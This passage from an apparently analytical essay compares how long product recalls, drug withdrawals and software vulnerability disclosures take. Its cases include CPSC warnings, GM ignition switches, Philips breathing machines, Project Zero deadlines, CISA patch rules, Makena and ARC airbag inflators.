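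The increase continued into 2026. In early June, the agency's acting chairman said the agency had already passed its 2025 total for recalls and warnings combined, though he did not give a separate figure for warnings (Feldman, 2026, *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman*).

CPSC presented the record as proof that it does not operate under a "gag rule". Section 6(b) does leave room for many named warnings, but the record is weaker evidence about disputes with a large manufacturer that has lawyers and a brand to protect. Product Safety Letter (2026) lists several warnings from March 2026 about little-known online sellers, including Chinese makers of heated insoles and snorkel masks who had not replied to the agency. Other warnings involve products that violate a mandatory standard, such as the infant walkers in a 2026 CPSC warning, and for these the agency doesn't need to give notice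 under section 6(b).

When a seller doesn't reply, a public warning works much like a default on expiry. But it doesn't get anyone a refund, and the seller can keep selling the product unless a shop or website removes it. The agency therefore also asks online marketplaces to take listings down, and sent more than 88,000 such requests in 2025.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had about 545 employees in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions*, and its budget request for 2026 covered 459.

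### The manufacturers' case for section 6(b)

Manufacturers argue that a later correction can't undo the damage from a wrong warning, because shops drop the product, customers remember the accusation, and few of them see the retraction. A well-known example comes from food, where section 6(b) doesn't apply. In June 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told consumers to avoid certain raw tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak. Investigators later traced the outbreak mainly to peppers. By then, tomato growers had lost more than $100 million, by industry estimates.

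Manufacturers also argue that quick disclosure could discourage cooperation. The agency depends on firms to report their own defects, and a firm may hesitate if its preliminary worries could appear in a press release the next day. Trade associations made both arguments against the agency's plan to loosen its procedures, according to CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023). Product Safety Letter (2026) reported that in August 2026 the National Association of Manufacturers asked for a procedure to determine that a hazard exists before the agency issues a unilateral warning.

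Accuracy is a good reason to let a firm check the facts, and 15 days is not an unreasonable time to do that for an ordinary hazard. Accuracy is a weaker reason to keep a product's name secret while babies are dying in it. The argument that confidentiality encourages firms to cooperate is harder to test. Peloton had confidentiality and still didn't report for more than two years, but nobody can count the firms that reported promptly because they trusted that their information would be kept confidential.

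### How many products come back

Recalled products often remain in people's homes after a recall notice. The agency's main measure of uptake is the correction rate, the share of recalled units that firms have refunded, replaced or repaired. In agency data presented at a 2017 workshop, the rate was about 65% overall but only about 6% for products that consumers already had. Firms can easily retrieve stock from warehouses and shops, so the overall rate is a poor measure of the danger remaining in homes.

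The 6% figure is probably too low, because people throw away cheap products without claiming a refund. GAO criticised the agency for relying on this one measure. It also found that only 61% of firms had sent in more than three-quarters of their required monthly progress reports. Fraud can inflate the figures. CPSC's *Request for Information Regarding Consumer Product Recall Fraud* (2026) describes people claiming refunds with fabricated photographs of destroyed products.

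People can die when few owners respond to a recall. When the agency repeated its Rock 'n Play warning in January 2023, it knew of about 100 deaths in the product, and at least eight of them had reportedly occurred after the recall.

### Vehicles

Carmakers have firmer deadlines. A manufacturer must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, within five working days of determining that the defect exists. It must then notify owners within 60 days of that report. If the repair isn't ready, it sends owners an interim notice about the danger and a second letter when they can book the work.

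The five days begin when the manufacturer determines that a defect exists. General Motors took about a decade to make that determination about its ignition switches. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags just before a possible crash.

GM engineers learned around 2004 that cars were stalling this way. The company treated the stalls as a matter of customer convenience, and in 2005 it rejected design changes partly because of their cost. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so later investigators struggled to see why newer cars behaved differently. NHTSA also missed chances to act, including in 2007, when its staff proposed investigating airbag failures in these cars and the agency decided against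 it.

A GM committee decided on a recall on 31 January 2014, and GM notified NHTSA on 7 February, five working days later. This met the reporting deadline only if counted from the committee's decision, but GM's duty to report had begun earlier, because a manufacturer can't postpone it by avoiding a formal conclusion. That May, GM admitted it had broken the rule and paid a $35 million penalty. The recall grew to about 2.6 million cars, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

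If the deadline clock had started at an outside event, such as the third similar complaint or a crash in which the airbags failed, GM could not have postponed it so easily. Regulators can also punish a late report, but the penalty does not help people who were hurt in the meantime.

NHTSA can investigate on its own, but that is slow too. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that the agency was missing its time targets for defect investigations.

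Owners are far more likely to act on a recall of a car than of a household product. Manufacturers can trace car owners through registration records, repairs are free, and a car is too valuable to throw away. Even so, a 2011 report by Congress's auditors put the average completion rate for vehicle recalls, meaning the share of vehicles repaired, at about 65%. Older cars tend to have lower rates because they have changed hands and their owners seldom visit a dealer.

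Some carmakers can now send repairs over the air as software updates. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on its Autosteer driving aid did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. It began sending out the update at about the same time, so owners did not have to visit a garage. NHTSA had opened its investigation 28 months earlier, in August 2021. The decision took most of the time and the remedy spread quickly, as with a hosted AI model.

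A repair that is delivered quickly may still not work. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Tesla's update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. A manufacturer can also fix a fault through an update without the regulator learning of it. When Tesla changed how its cars detected emergency vehicles in September 2021, NHTSA asked why it had not filed a recall and reminded the company that a safety repair requires a recall even when delivered as software.

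### Medical devices

The FDA sorts recalls of medical devices into three classes:

- Class I means a reasonable probability that using the device will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II means that the harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or that serious harm is unlikely.
- Class III means that the device is not likely to cause harm.

The manufacturer normally starts the recall and the FDA assigns the class afterwards, so the class can't speed up the decision to recall. It affects how widely the manufacturer must spread the warning and how closely the FDA checks the manufacturer's work.

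On 14 June 2021 Philips announced a recall of millions of breathing machines, mostly devices that keep people's airways open during sleep. The foam that muffled their noise could break down, and patients could inhale the resulting particles or gases. The FDA classified it as a Class I recall.

FDA inspectors later found that Philips had known of problems with the foam since around October 2015, and that its supplier had confirmed them in August 2016. The recall therefore came at least five years and eight months after the company learned of the problems. Journalists at ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* traced complaints back to 2010, which would make the interval about 11 years.

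Most of this delay happened at the report stage. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the FDA only 30 reports that it linked to the foam breaking down. In the following year the FDA received more than 21,000, including 124 that mentioned a death. These reports don't prove that the foam caused the harm, and publicity encourages people to file them. But with 30 reports in ten years, the FDA had little reason to suspect a problem on this scale.

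The recall was also slow. In March 2022, nine months after the announcement, the FDA ordered Philips to notify patients again because its earlier efforts had been inadequate. Many patients waited more than a year for a replacement. Meanwhile, they had to choose between using a machine that might be harming them and leaving their sleep apnoea untreated, which is also risky. People on ventilators could not safely stop using them without another machine.

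### The European Union

In the European Union, authorities can name a product without a procedure like section 6(b). Under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, manufacturers must report a dangerous product immediately through an online portal. National authorities share the measures they take through a rapid alert system called Safety Gate. Its public website shows each product's name, a photograph, the risk and the action taken.

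Under the EU's general rules on market surveillance, an authority must normally give a firm at least ten working days to respond before acting. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first and hear the firm afterwards.

The regulation also gives online marketplaces two working days to carry out an authority's order to remove a dangerous listing, and three to deal with safety notices from anyone else. Recall notices may not describe a recall as "voluntary" or "precautionary", because such words make the danger sound smaller. Safety Gate carried 4,137 alerts in 2024, but that count does not measure how long the products had been on sale before anyone acted.

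## How long software flaws take to disclose and fix

A researcher who finds a security flaw in an iPhone has no legal power to make Apple fix it, but within three months software makers fix most of the flaws that Google's researchers report. The journals that received Ben Mol's complaints took a median of 38 months to decide them. One important difference is that the person who reports a software flaw also sets the deadline.

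### How coordinated disclosure works

Programmers call such a hole a vulnerability, and they call the company or volunteer project responsible for the software the vendor. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and the public later:

1. The finder privately sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw and a publication date.
2. The vendor checks the report, then writes and tests a patch.
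3. The vendor releases the patch, and users install it.
4. The finder publishes the details when the time is up, whether or not the vendor has acted.

The last step, publication, puts pressure on the vendor. If a software vendor doesn't respond, the finder will publish a description of the flaw on a date the vendor already knows, and customers will ask why there is no patch. A juicer company that doesn't respond to a safety agency, by contrast, can usually keep selling its juicers. The finder can publish without the vendor's consent or a regulator's ruling, so disputing the report doesn't extend the deadline.

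For over a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors choose when to publish flaws, according to the disclosure FAQ of Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero now gives vendors a deadline. It publishes the details immediately if a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, so a vendor can't keep the flaw secret by dismissing the report.

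This arrangement depends on a finder who is willing to publish. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it had not yet published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, although its own deadline had passed. It gave the people responsible for the software another 30 days.

### Project Zero's rules

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a rule known as 90+30. Vendors had 90 days to release a patch, and users then had 30 days to install it before the team published the details. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* explains how this worked in different cases:

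- If the vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published on day 77.
- If there was no patch by day 90, the team published at once.
- If the vendor promised a patch by day 104, it could ask for a 14-day grace period. The team then published on day 120.
- If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90, with a possible three-day grace period.

By July 2025 the team had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension gave vendors 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of design flaws in computer processors.

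On 13 November 2026 the team replaced 90+30 with a flat 90 days from the report, falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and could no longer keep negotiating with vendors over whether a flaw counted as fixed or whether the grace period applied. The team still tracks fixes, but they no longer affect the publication date. A computer can now calculate that date from the report date alone, and vendors have much less to dispute.

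Other finders use different windows. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders and vendors work together, has traditionally allowed 45 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, has traditionally allowed 120 days.

| Finder or coordinator | Time from report to publication |
|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days |
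| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely patch |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 days for the rest |

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argued that it should not, because attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. But a serious flaw does more damage if they find it, so there is good reason to fix it sooner. Project Zero can ignore severity more safely than most organizations because it reports only flaws with a substantial impact. A company that receives every kind of report, including ways around an AI model's safeguards, probably needs to grade them by severity.

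### How long vendors take

Schoen (2022) analysed the flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021. Vendors took an average of 61 days to fix them, and the average fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for 2021. Vendors fixed 84% of the flaws within 90 days and another 10% during the grace period. The developers of Linux, a free operating system, took an average of 25 days, and Microsoft took 83. Schoen suspected that Microsoft was slower partly because it releases most of its updates once a month.

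Since July 2025, Project Zero has published the dates of individual reports. Its 2025 table covers reports from June to December, and its 2026 table runs to 3 November. The 57 closed reports in the 2026 table have a median fix time of 42 days. This figure is too low because it leaves out open reports, the same problem as in Shivantha and colleagues' first estimate for journals. A fairer calculation uses only reports that are at least 90 days old and counts the unfixed ones as the slowest.

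| | Reported June to December 2025 | Reported January to 5 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 38 | 46 |
| Fixed within 90 days | 24 (63%) | 37 (80%) |
| Fixed later | 13 (34%) | 3 (7%) |
| Unfixed at the last update | 1 (3%) | 6 (13%) |
| Median fix time | 76.5 days | 70.5 days |

Vendors met the deadline more often in 2026, but the samples are small and cover different products. The lists of closed reports can also include flaws that the vendor decided not to fix.

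Five of the six overdue reports from 2026 concern Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. The two oldest had been open for 231 days. Project Zero lists its employer's missed deadlines alongside everyone else's, which suggests it is independent. These delays show that the threat of publication doesn't always get flaws fixed on time, even at a company that knows exactly how the policy works.

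These figures probably make the software industry look faster than it is. Schoen warned that vendors may prioritize Project Zero's reports because the team is reliable and known to publish on time. Vendors could easily take longer to fix a flaw reported by an unknown researcher who sets no deadline.

Schoen also broke down the time taken to fix flaws in web browsers whose source code is public. On average, developers took 8.8 days to write a patch and add it to the public code, then another 37.3 days to release a browser version containing it. For WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari, the second step took 61 days. Between the patch becoming public and the release, attackers could read the patch and work out the flaw before ordinary users could install the fix.

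### From a patch to a protected user

The patch gap is the time between when a fix is released and when users install it. It belongs to the uptake stage, but many products have an extra delay before that stage. For example, if a chip company fixes its driver, a phone maker has to add the new driver to its own software before anyone can install it. Willis, the head of Project Zero, called this delay the "upstream patch gap".

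In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began announcing each flaw report within about a week of sending it, to shorten the delay between a supplier releasing a fix and other companies adding it to their products. The announcement names the vendor and product and gives the report date and disclosure deadline, but no technical details. A phone maker can then ask its chip supplier when to expect a fix.

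Even Project Zero can rarely tell when protection reaches users. Its 2026 table lists the first known protected device as "unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports. In one case from the 2025 table, Samsung fixed a flaw in its image software on 7 October 2025, and the first phone known to have the fix, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, received it 21 days later, on 28 October. Many other phones would have waited longer.

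Attackers have become much faster at using this gap. The security company Mandiant, which Google owns, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Silvanovich now treats it as zero, which she called a reasonable but imperfect model, because AI can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out almost immediately what the patch changed. She therefore dropped the 30 days that the old rule gave users to install a patch, since keeping the details secret no longer protected them much once the patch was public.

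Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before the vendor has a fix, in which case the flaw is known as a zero-day. CyberScoop's *Project Zero disclosure policy change puts vendors on early notice* cited a Mandiant report that three of the four most-exploited flaws of 2024 began as zero-days. A faster patch still helps with these flaws, but until it arrives users may need an interim measure such as turning off the affected feature.

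AI may also make early announcements riskier. Willis described Project Zero's notices as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and the security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about them (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, and who could have exploited it well before the public patch. Project Zero's notices give only a product name, which is probably less useful than that hint, but the margin of safety is smaller than it was in 2025.

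### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

Project Zero's deadline applies to the vendor, but US government agencies also have deadlines for installing patches. In 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used and the date by which civilian federal agencies must deal with each one. By early December 2026 the catalogue had 1,814 flaws with due dates, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*.

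Deadlines for addressing software flaws can be very short. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until that Thursday to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

CISA replaced the 2021 rules with a new directive on 10 June 2026. Agencies must now answer four questions about each flaw on each system:

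- Can outsiders reach the system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the system or only partial control?

The answers produce deadlines of three to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The least urgent flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. Agencies have three days to fix the most urgent ones and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. Tenable, a security company, describes this most urgent group as all catalogued flaws that give an attacker total control. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, described it more narrowly, as flaws that meet all four conditions. The new deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, after a 180-day preparation period.

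According to the text reproduced by Red Sky Alliance, the directive's clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue or when the agency records it on one of its systems, whichever happens first. An agency therefore can't postpone the deadline for a catalogued flaw by delaying its own paperwork, which makes this a better starting point than the one General Motors had for its ignition switches.

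An agency can get more time for a full repair by reducing the danger, for example by disconnecting a vulnerable system from the internet. Agencies therefore have a reason to take interim measures early, and they can do so without asking CISA for an extension. The deadline can also become shorter. If attackers start using a flaw that seemed minor, CISA can add it to the catalogue, which brings the deadline forward.

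Under the 2021 rules, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The catalogue also includes only flaws known to have been exploited, so it helps only after an attack.

### The EU's reporting deadlines

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for the report stage. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives three deadlines:

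- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attacks
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available

The same rules cover severe security incidents, except that the final report is due within a month. Manufacturers file through a single online platform, which normally passes the information to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency at the same time. In exceptional circumstances, the national team can delay sharing it with other countries.

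The first two deadlines leave little room for a delay like Peloton's. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a customer complaint or a news story can trigger them as easily as the manufacturer's own tests. Manufacturers must also report attacks on products they no longer support, though they don't have to search their old products for flaws. Someone at the company still has to decide when a complaint amounts to knowledge of an attack, and a manufacturer that wanted more time would probably argue about when that happened.

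The 14-day deadline for the final report starts when a fix becomes available, so a manufacturer that never produces a fix never has to file the report. The authorities will still know about the problem from the earlier notifications. But the reporting rules set no deadline for the fix, and most of the Act's other obligations don't apply until 11 December 2027.

### Floods of AI-found flaws

AI has made finding flaws much faster but hasn't sped up the later stages as much. On 25 August 2026, Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's image software. Schoen's figures for all of 2021 include only 11 Apple flaws.

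Anthropic has been using its Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. It publishes running totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted these totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
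| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched more than 500 flaws in those five months, but the number still unpatched tripled. Many of the reports were recent, so the low share patched doesn't mean maintainers had missed their deadlines on the rest. They had responded to 3,635 reports.

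Findings wait in a second queue before they reach maintainers. Claude had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 reports through this route. It sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without this outside review. These may include false alarms, and the 94% rate may not apply to them because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious.

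A report of a real flaw can still be inaccurate or redundant. VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out that Claude had rated its findings as more severe than outside reviewers did. It also found that another company had discovered and fixed one of the flaws well before Anthropic reported it.

The developers of curl, a free program that transfers data on billions of devices, ended their cash rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after people sent them large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. A false report takes almost no effort to write, but a volunteer may need hours to show that it is wrong. If every report started a binding deadline, people could use up a vendor's time by sending more reports. A report therefore has to pass some quality check before the deadline starts, and Silvanovich wrote that vendors can reasonably treat low-quality reports differently.

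### Shorter or longer windows

Maintainers with hundreds of reports need more time for each one, which is a reason to lengthen disclosure windows. But when one AI model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so every extra day of secrecy carries more risk.

Rediscovery matters so much because the chance of it grows with time. If the chance that an attacker independently finds a flaw is *p* on any given day, the chance of this happening within *T* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. The two daily rates below are invented.

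| Daily chance of rediscovery | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5.8% | 16.5% |
| 2% | 45.5% | 83.8% |

At the lower rate, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 reduces the risk by about 11 percentage points, which may not justify rushing a patch. At the higher rate, it reduces the risk by about 38 points. The shorter window helps only if the vendor fixes the flaw within 30 days, since otherwise the finder publishes it before it is fixed.

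Project Zero and Anthropic have both decided that rediscovery is now common enough to justify shorter windows. Anthropic will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, down from 30. To limit the burden on maintainers, it suggests a patch or workaround where possible and agrees on a pace with them before sending many reports to one project. It will negotiate a longer timeline for flaws that can't be fixed quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. The new limits don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

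### Do fixed deadlines endanger users?

Vendors object that a finder who publishes an unfixed flaw helps criminals attack people who cannot protect themselves. Those people did nothing to cause the delay, and many will never have heard of the deadline.

Project Zero argues in its FAQ that publishing a flaw has little short-term effect on attackers. A working attack often needs several flaws, and the team usually publishes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another way in. The team also argues that patches usually arrive soon after a missed deadline, and that the threat of publication makes vendors patch faster in all other cases. Of 2,131 flaws, it had published only 95 without a patch by July 2025.

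Parts of this answer are less convincing now. It relies on attacks taking a lot of work to build, but Silvanovich's own case for the new policy is that AI has made them quick to build. Late patches also don't always arrive soon after the deadline, since four of the six overdue flaws in the 2026 table were more than three months past theirs. The argument about incentives holds up better, and rediscovery has strengthened it, because keeping quiet about an unfixed flaw protects users less than it once did.

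Vendors raised two other worries while Project Zero was preparing the new policy. Engineers might fix a flaw with a deadline before a more dangerous one without a deadline, and a vendor with no hope of meeting a 30-day limit might stop trying. The team had already acknowledged that some vendors put its reports ahead of others, and its solution was for more finders to set deadlines. The second worry was one reason the team chose to shorten the window in steps, which gives vendors until January 2028 to learn to produce a patch in 30 days.

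## The three records compared, and how procedure is used to stall

Journals, safety agencies and software makers lose time at different stages of a correction. The table gives a typical time for each stage, or individual cases where no typical time exists.

| | Retractions | Product recalls | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Report | One email to the editor | By law, 24 hours to about ten working days for household goods; 27 months for Peloton and at least 68 for Philips | One email to the vendor |
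| Decision | Median of 38 months from the complaint | About four weeks on Fast Track; years if the firm contests the recall | Median of 70.5 days, including the patch |
| Remedy | Sometimes months to publish the notice | Days for some car software; over a year for many Philips patients | Included above |
| Uptake | Researchers cite some papers for years afterwards | About 6% of household products already with consumers; about 65% of vehicles | Rarely known |
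| Who controls the clock? | The editor | The firm until it reports, then the firm and the agency | The finder |
| What happens when time runs out? | Nothing | The firm may pay a fine for reporting late, but sales usually continue | The finder publishes the flaw |
| Does anyone warn the public meanwhile? | Only if the editor publishes an expression of concern | Sometimes, and not always by product name | Project Zero names the product within about a week |

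These times measure different things. The retraction figure of 38 months is the time from complaint to decision in a single team's campaign, adjusted for complaints still pending. It isn't comparable with the two years that studies usually find between publication and retraction. The recall times come from notorious cases, and the software figure comes from Project Zero, whose reports vendors probably prioritize.

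A difference of a few months between columns therefore means little. But 38 months is about 16 times as long as 70.5 days, and differences in measurement are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Who bears the cost of silence

The best explanation for the gap is who suffers when a complaint goes unanswered. When an editor ignores a complaint about a false drug trial, patients bear the risk. A vendor that ignores Project Zero suffers too, because its customers learn that it left a known security hole open.

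A rival explanation is that software flaws are easier to prove. This is partly true. A finder can often send the vendor code that triggers the flaw, and the vendor can run it the same day, while a journal editor can't rerun a clinical trial from 2015.

The difficulty of the facts only partly explains the delays, though. Spectre and Meltdown were unusually hard flaws to fix, and vendors still got only 216 days. Two contraception journals received complaints from the same team, and one resolved most of them while the other resolved none. Amazon and CPSC, the US product safety agency, agreed that certain products were dangerous, then spent more than five years disputing whether Amazon had to recall them.

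A firm can profit from an objection it expects to lose. Suppose a product earns $200,000 a day, and an objection keeps it on sale for another 100 days but costs $2 million in legal fees. The firm gains $18 million even if it loses. If sales stop while the authority considers the objection, the firm spends the same $2 million and earns nothing, so it has a reason to object only if it might win.

Google's phones are a counterexample. Five of the six overdue reports in Project Zero's 2026 table concern Android and Pixel products, even though Google's own researchers set the deadlines and publish the flaws when the deadlines pass, which should push Google to fix them quickly. Perhaps the patches were difficult, or perhaps publication does Google little harm, since few people consider unfixed flaws when choosing a phone. A deadline works poorly when the party responsible loses little by missing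 it.

The publisher Karger is also an exception, but in the other direction. It decided complaints in a median of seven months, although it faced no greater penalty for silence than other publishers did. Good management can make a process fast without any threat, but an authority can't count on every firm being well managed.

### Rights that can become delays

Due process gives an accused party several ways to slow a case down, and each of them exists for a good reason.

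| What the party does | What the right protects | Sign of honest use | Sign of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds consent to publicity | Its reputation, if the accusation is false | It identifies the error and offers a correction | It objects to any warning that names it |
| Asks for an extension | Its chance to answer with evidence | It names a task, such as a laboratory test, and a finishing date | It asks at the last minute, names no task, and then asks again |
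| Contests jurisdiction | Everyone, from officials who exceed their powers | It raises the point early and protects users meanwhile | It raises the point only after losing on the facts |
| Requests the fullest hearing available | Its chance to challenge disputed evidence | It lists facts that witnesses could settle | Both sides already agree on the facts |
| Produces documents late or in bulk | Its need for time to search properly | It sends the most relevant files early, with an index | It sends thousands of unsorted pages just before a deadline |
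| Claims confidentiality | Trade secrets and private data | It marks particular passages and supplies an edited copy | It marks everything |
| Offers a partial fix | Users who depend on the product | It measures how much danger remains | It asks the authority to close the case before anyone has measured |
| Sues or threatens to sue | Its access to a neutral judge | It asks for a quick ruling on a narrow question | It threatens critics, or tries to suspend all protection until the last appeal |

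These signs are rules of thumb, and a well-advised firm can imitate the signs of good faith. Requiring an authority to prove bad faith before refusing an extension would also add another point of dispute. It is usually more useful to ask whether users are protected while the firm exercises its right.

In disputes over publicity, honest and tactical objections can look similar. Gregg described a 1982 case that began after four infants choked to death on squeeze toys. CPSC examined similar toys and decided that four made by Danara International could also choke a child. The company refused to change them, then sued to stop a press release, arguing that it was entitled to a hearing on the release's accuracy. The judge found the information fair and accurate and ruled that the law did not require a hearing.

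Dreamland Baby, which makes weighted blankets for infants, had a better case when it objected to CPSC's warning against such products. In September 2026, a federal judge sent the dispute back to the agency. According to Law360's *CPSC Told To Explain Warning Against Weighted Baby Blankets*, the judge held that CPSC had not adequately explained its position or its refusal to retract the warning. The ruling shows that an agency can publish a warning without adequately explaining it and that a lawsuit can expose this, but it doesn't establish that the blankets are safe.

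A company can also be right that an agency broke procedure even when the agency's facts are correct. In a 1989 case about children's dolls, a court found that CPSC had broken the notice rules in section 6(b) when it published a press release. The court still refused to order a retraction, because the release was neither inaccurate nor misleading.

Companies sometimes claim confidentiality for reasons that have little to do with secrets. In the 1980s C.P. Chemical, a maker of foam insulation, went to court to stop CPSC from releasing documents about its product. The company accepted that the agency had followed the rules, but worried that the public would confuse its foam with a banned kind. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding the documents.

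Partial fixes are harder to judge because they often do some good. In July 2015, after two children died under falling MALM dressers, IKEA offered owners free kits to fasten the dressers to a wall. An anchored dresser is much less likely to fall, but the kit protects only children whose parents install it. A toddler died under one of the dressers in February 2016, and IKEA announced a recall that June, 11 months after it began offering the kits. If an authority had required IKEA to report how many owners had installed the kits, it could have seen much earlier whether the offer was working.

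A lawsuit against an authority puts its decision before a judge who can uphold it, whereas threats against a critic, like those against Ben Mol, make it riskier to complain.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The FDA approved it in 2011 under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it runs another trial to confirm the benefit. That trial found no benefit, as The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reported.

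| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the maker requests a hearing | 0 |
| August 2021 | FDA grants the hearing | 10 |
| October 2022 | FDA holds the hearing | 24 |
| 6 March 2023 | Deadline for written arguments about the hearing | 29 |
| 6 April 2023 | FDA withdraws its approval | 30 |

Makena stayed on the market for those two and a half years, as Craven (2023) noted in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. The hearing itself lasted three days. According to FDA, the drug centre, the manufacturer Covis and members of the public gave presentations, which were followed by questions. An advisory committee then voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market.

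Covis requested the most elaborate procedure available, but the company did not set the schedule. FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it. Before that, FDA's staff had taken more than a year after the trial's 2019 results to propose withdrawal.

Covis (2023) made a serious argument for keeping Makena available to women at higher risk of premature birth while the company ran another trial. Makena was the only approved treatment for these women, and most participants in the failed trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk than the women in the original study. An earlier advisory committee, in 2019, had backed withdrawal by only nine votes to seven. But the lack of an alternative doesn't make a drug effective, and a drug that doesn't work still has side effects.

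FDA's decision took effect the same day and, according to FDA (2023), also covered eight generic versions. The agency withdrew the drug without a full recall, since it recognised that suppliers had already distributed a limited amount.

Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, while the Makena decision was still pending. Under the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, a company facing the withdrawal of an accelerated approval no longer gets a hearing like Makena's. It instead gets:

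- notice of the proposal and the reasons for it
- a meeting with the FDA commissioner or a delegate
- a written appeal to an official who did not take part in the proposal
- a public comment period
- an advisory committee meeting, if the company requests one and no committee has already advised on the withdrawal

The last condition would probably have prevented Covis from insisting on a second committee, because one had already voted in 2019. The Act also lets FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, which could shorten the discovery stage.

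The reform keeps the main protections and drops the step that took longest to arrange, but it sets no deadline for FDA to finish, so the agency could still take years. JD Supra, which publishes commentary by law firms, cited Makena's lengthy docket as evidence that manufacturers will probably still have an adequate opportunity to propose solutions before FDA withdraws a drug.

### ARC airbag inflators

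An airbag inflator is a metal canister that fills the bag with gas during a crash. If it bursts, it can throw metal fragments at the people in the car. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has been investigating inflators made by Tennessee-based ARC Automotive since 2015. The investigation started after inflators blew apart in a Kia and a Chrysler minivan, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Retreats From Massive ARC Air Bag Recall*.

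NHTSA asked ARC for a recall on 27 April 2023. ARC refused in a letter on 11 May (ARC Automotive, 2023). In September the agency announced an initial decision that the inflators were defective and scheduled a public hearing for October, which it must hold before it can seek a court-ordered recall. Fortune's *The feds wants to force a Tennessee company to recall 52 million* (2023) reported that ARC denied any defect, called the agency's case a hypothesis and disputed its authority.

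In August 2024, NHTSA published a supplemental initial decision. In it, the agency repeated the finding in more detail, made sure the finding covered every affected manufacturer and vehicle, and invited another round of comments. Then on 18 December 2024 the agency decided it needed to investigate further. Fortune (2024) reported that NHTSA planned to send more questions to ARC, carmakers and airbag assemblers, and might take more public comments before considering a final decision.

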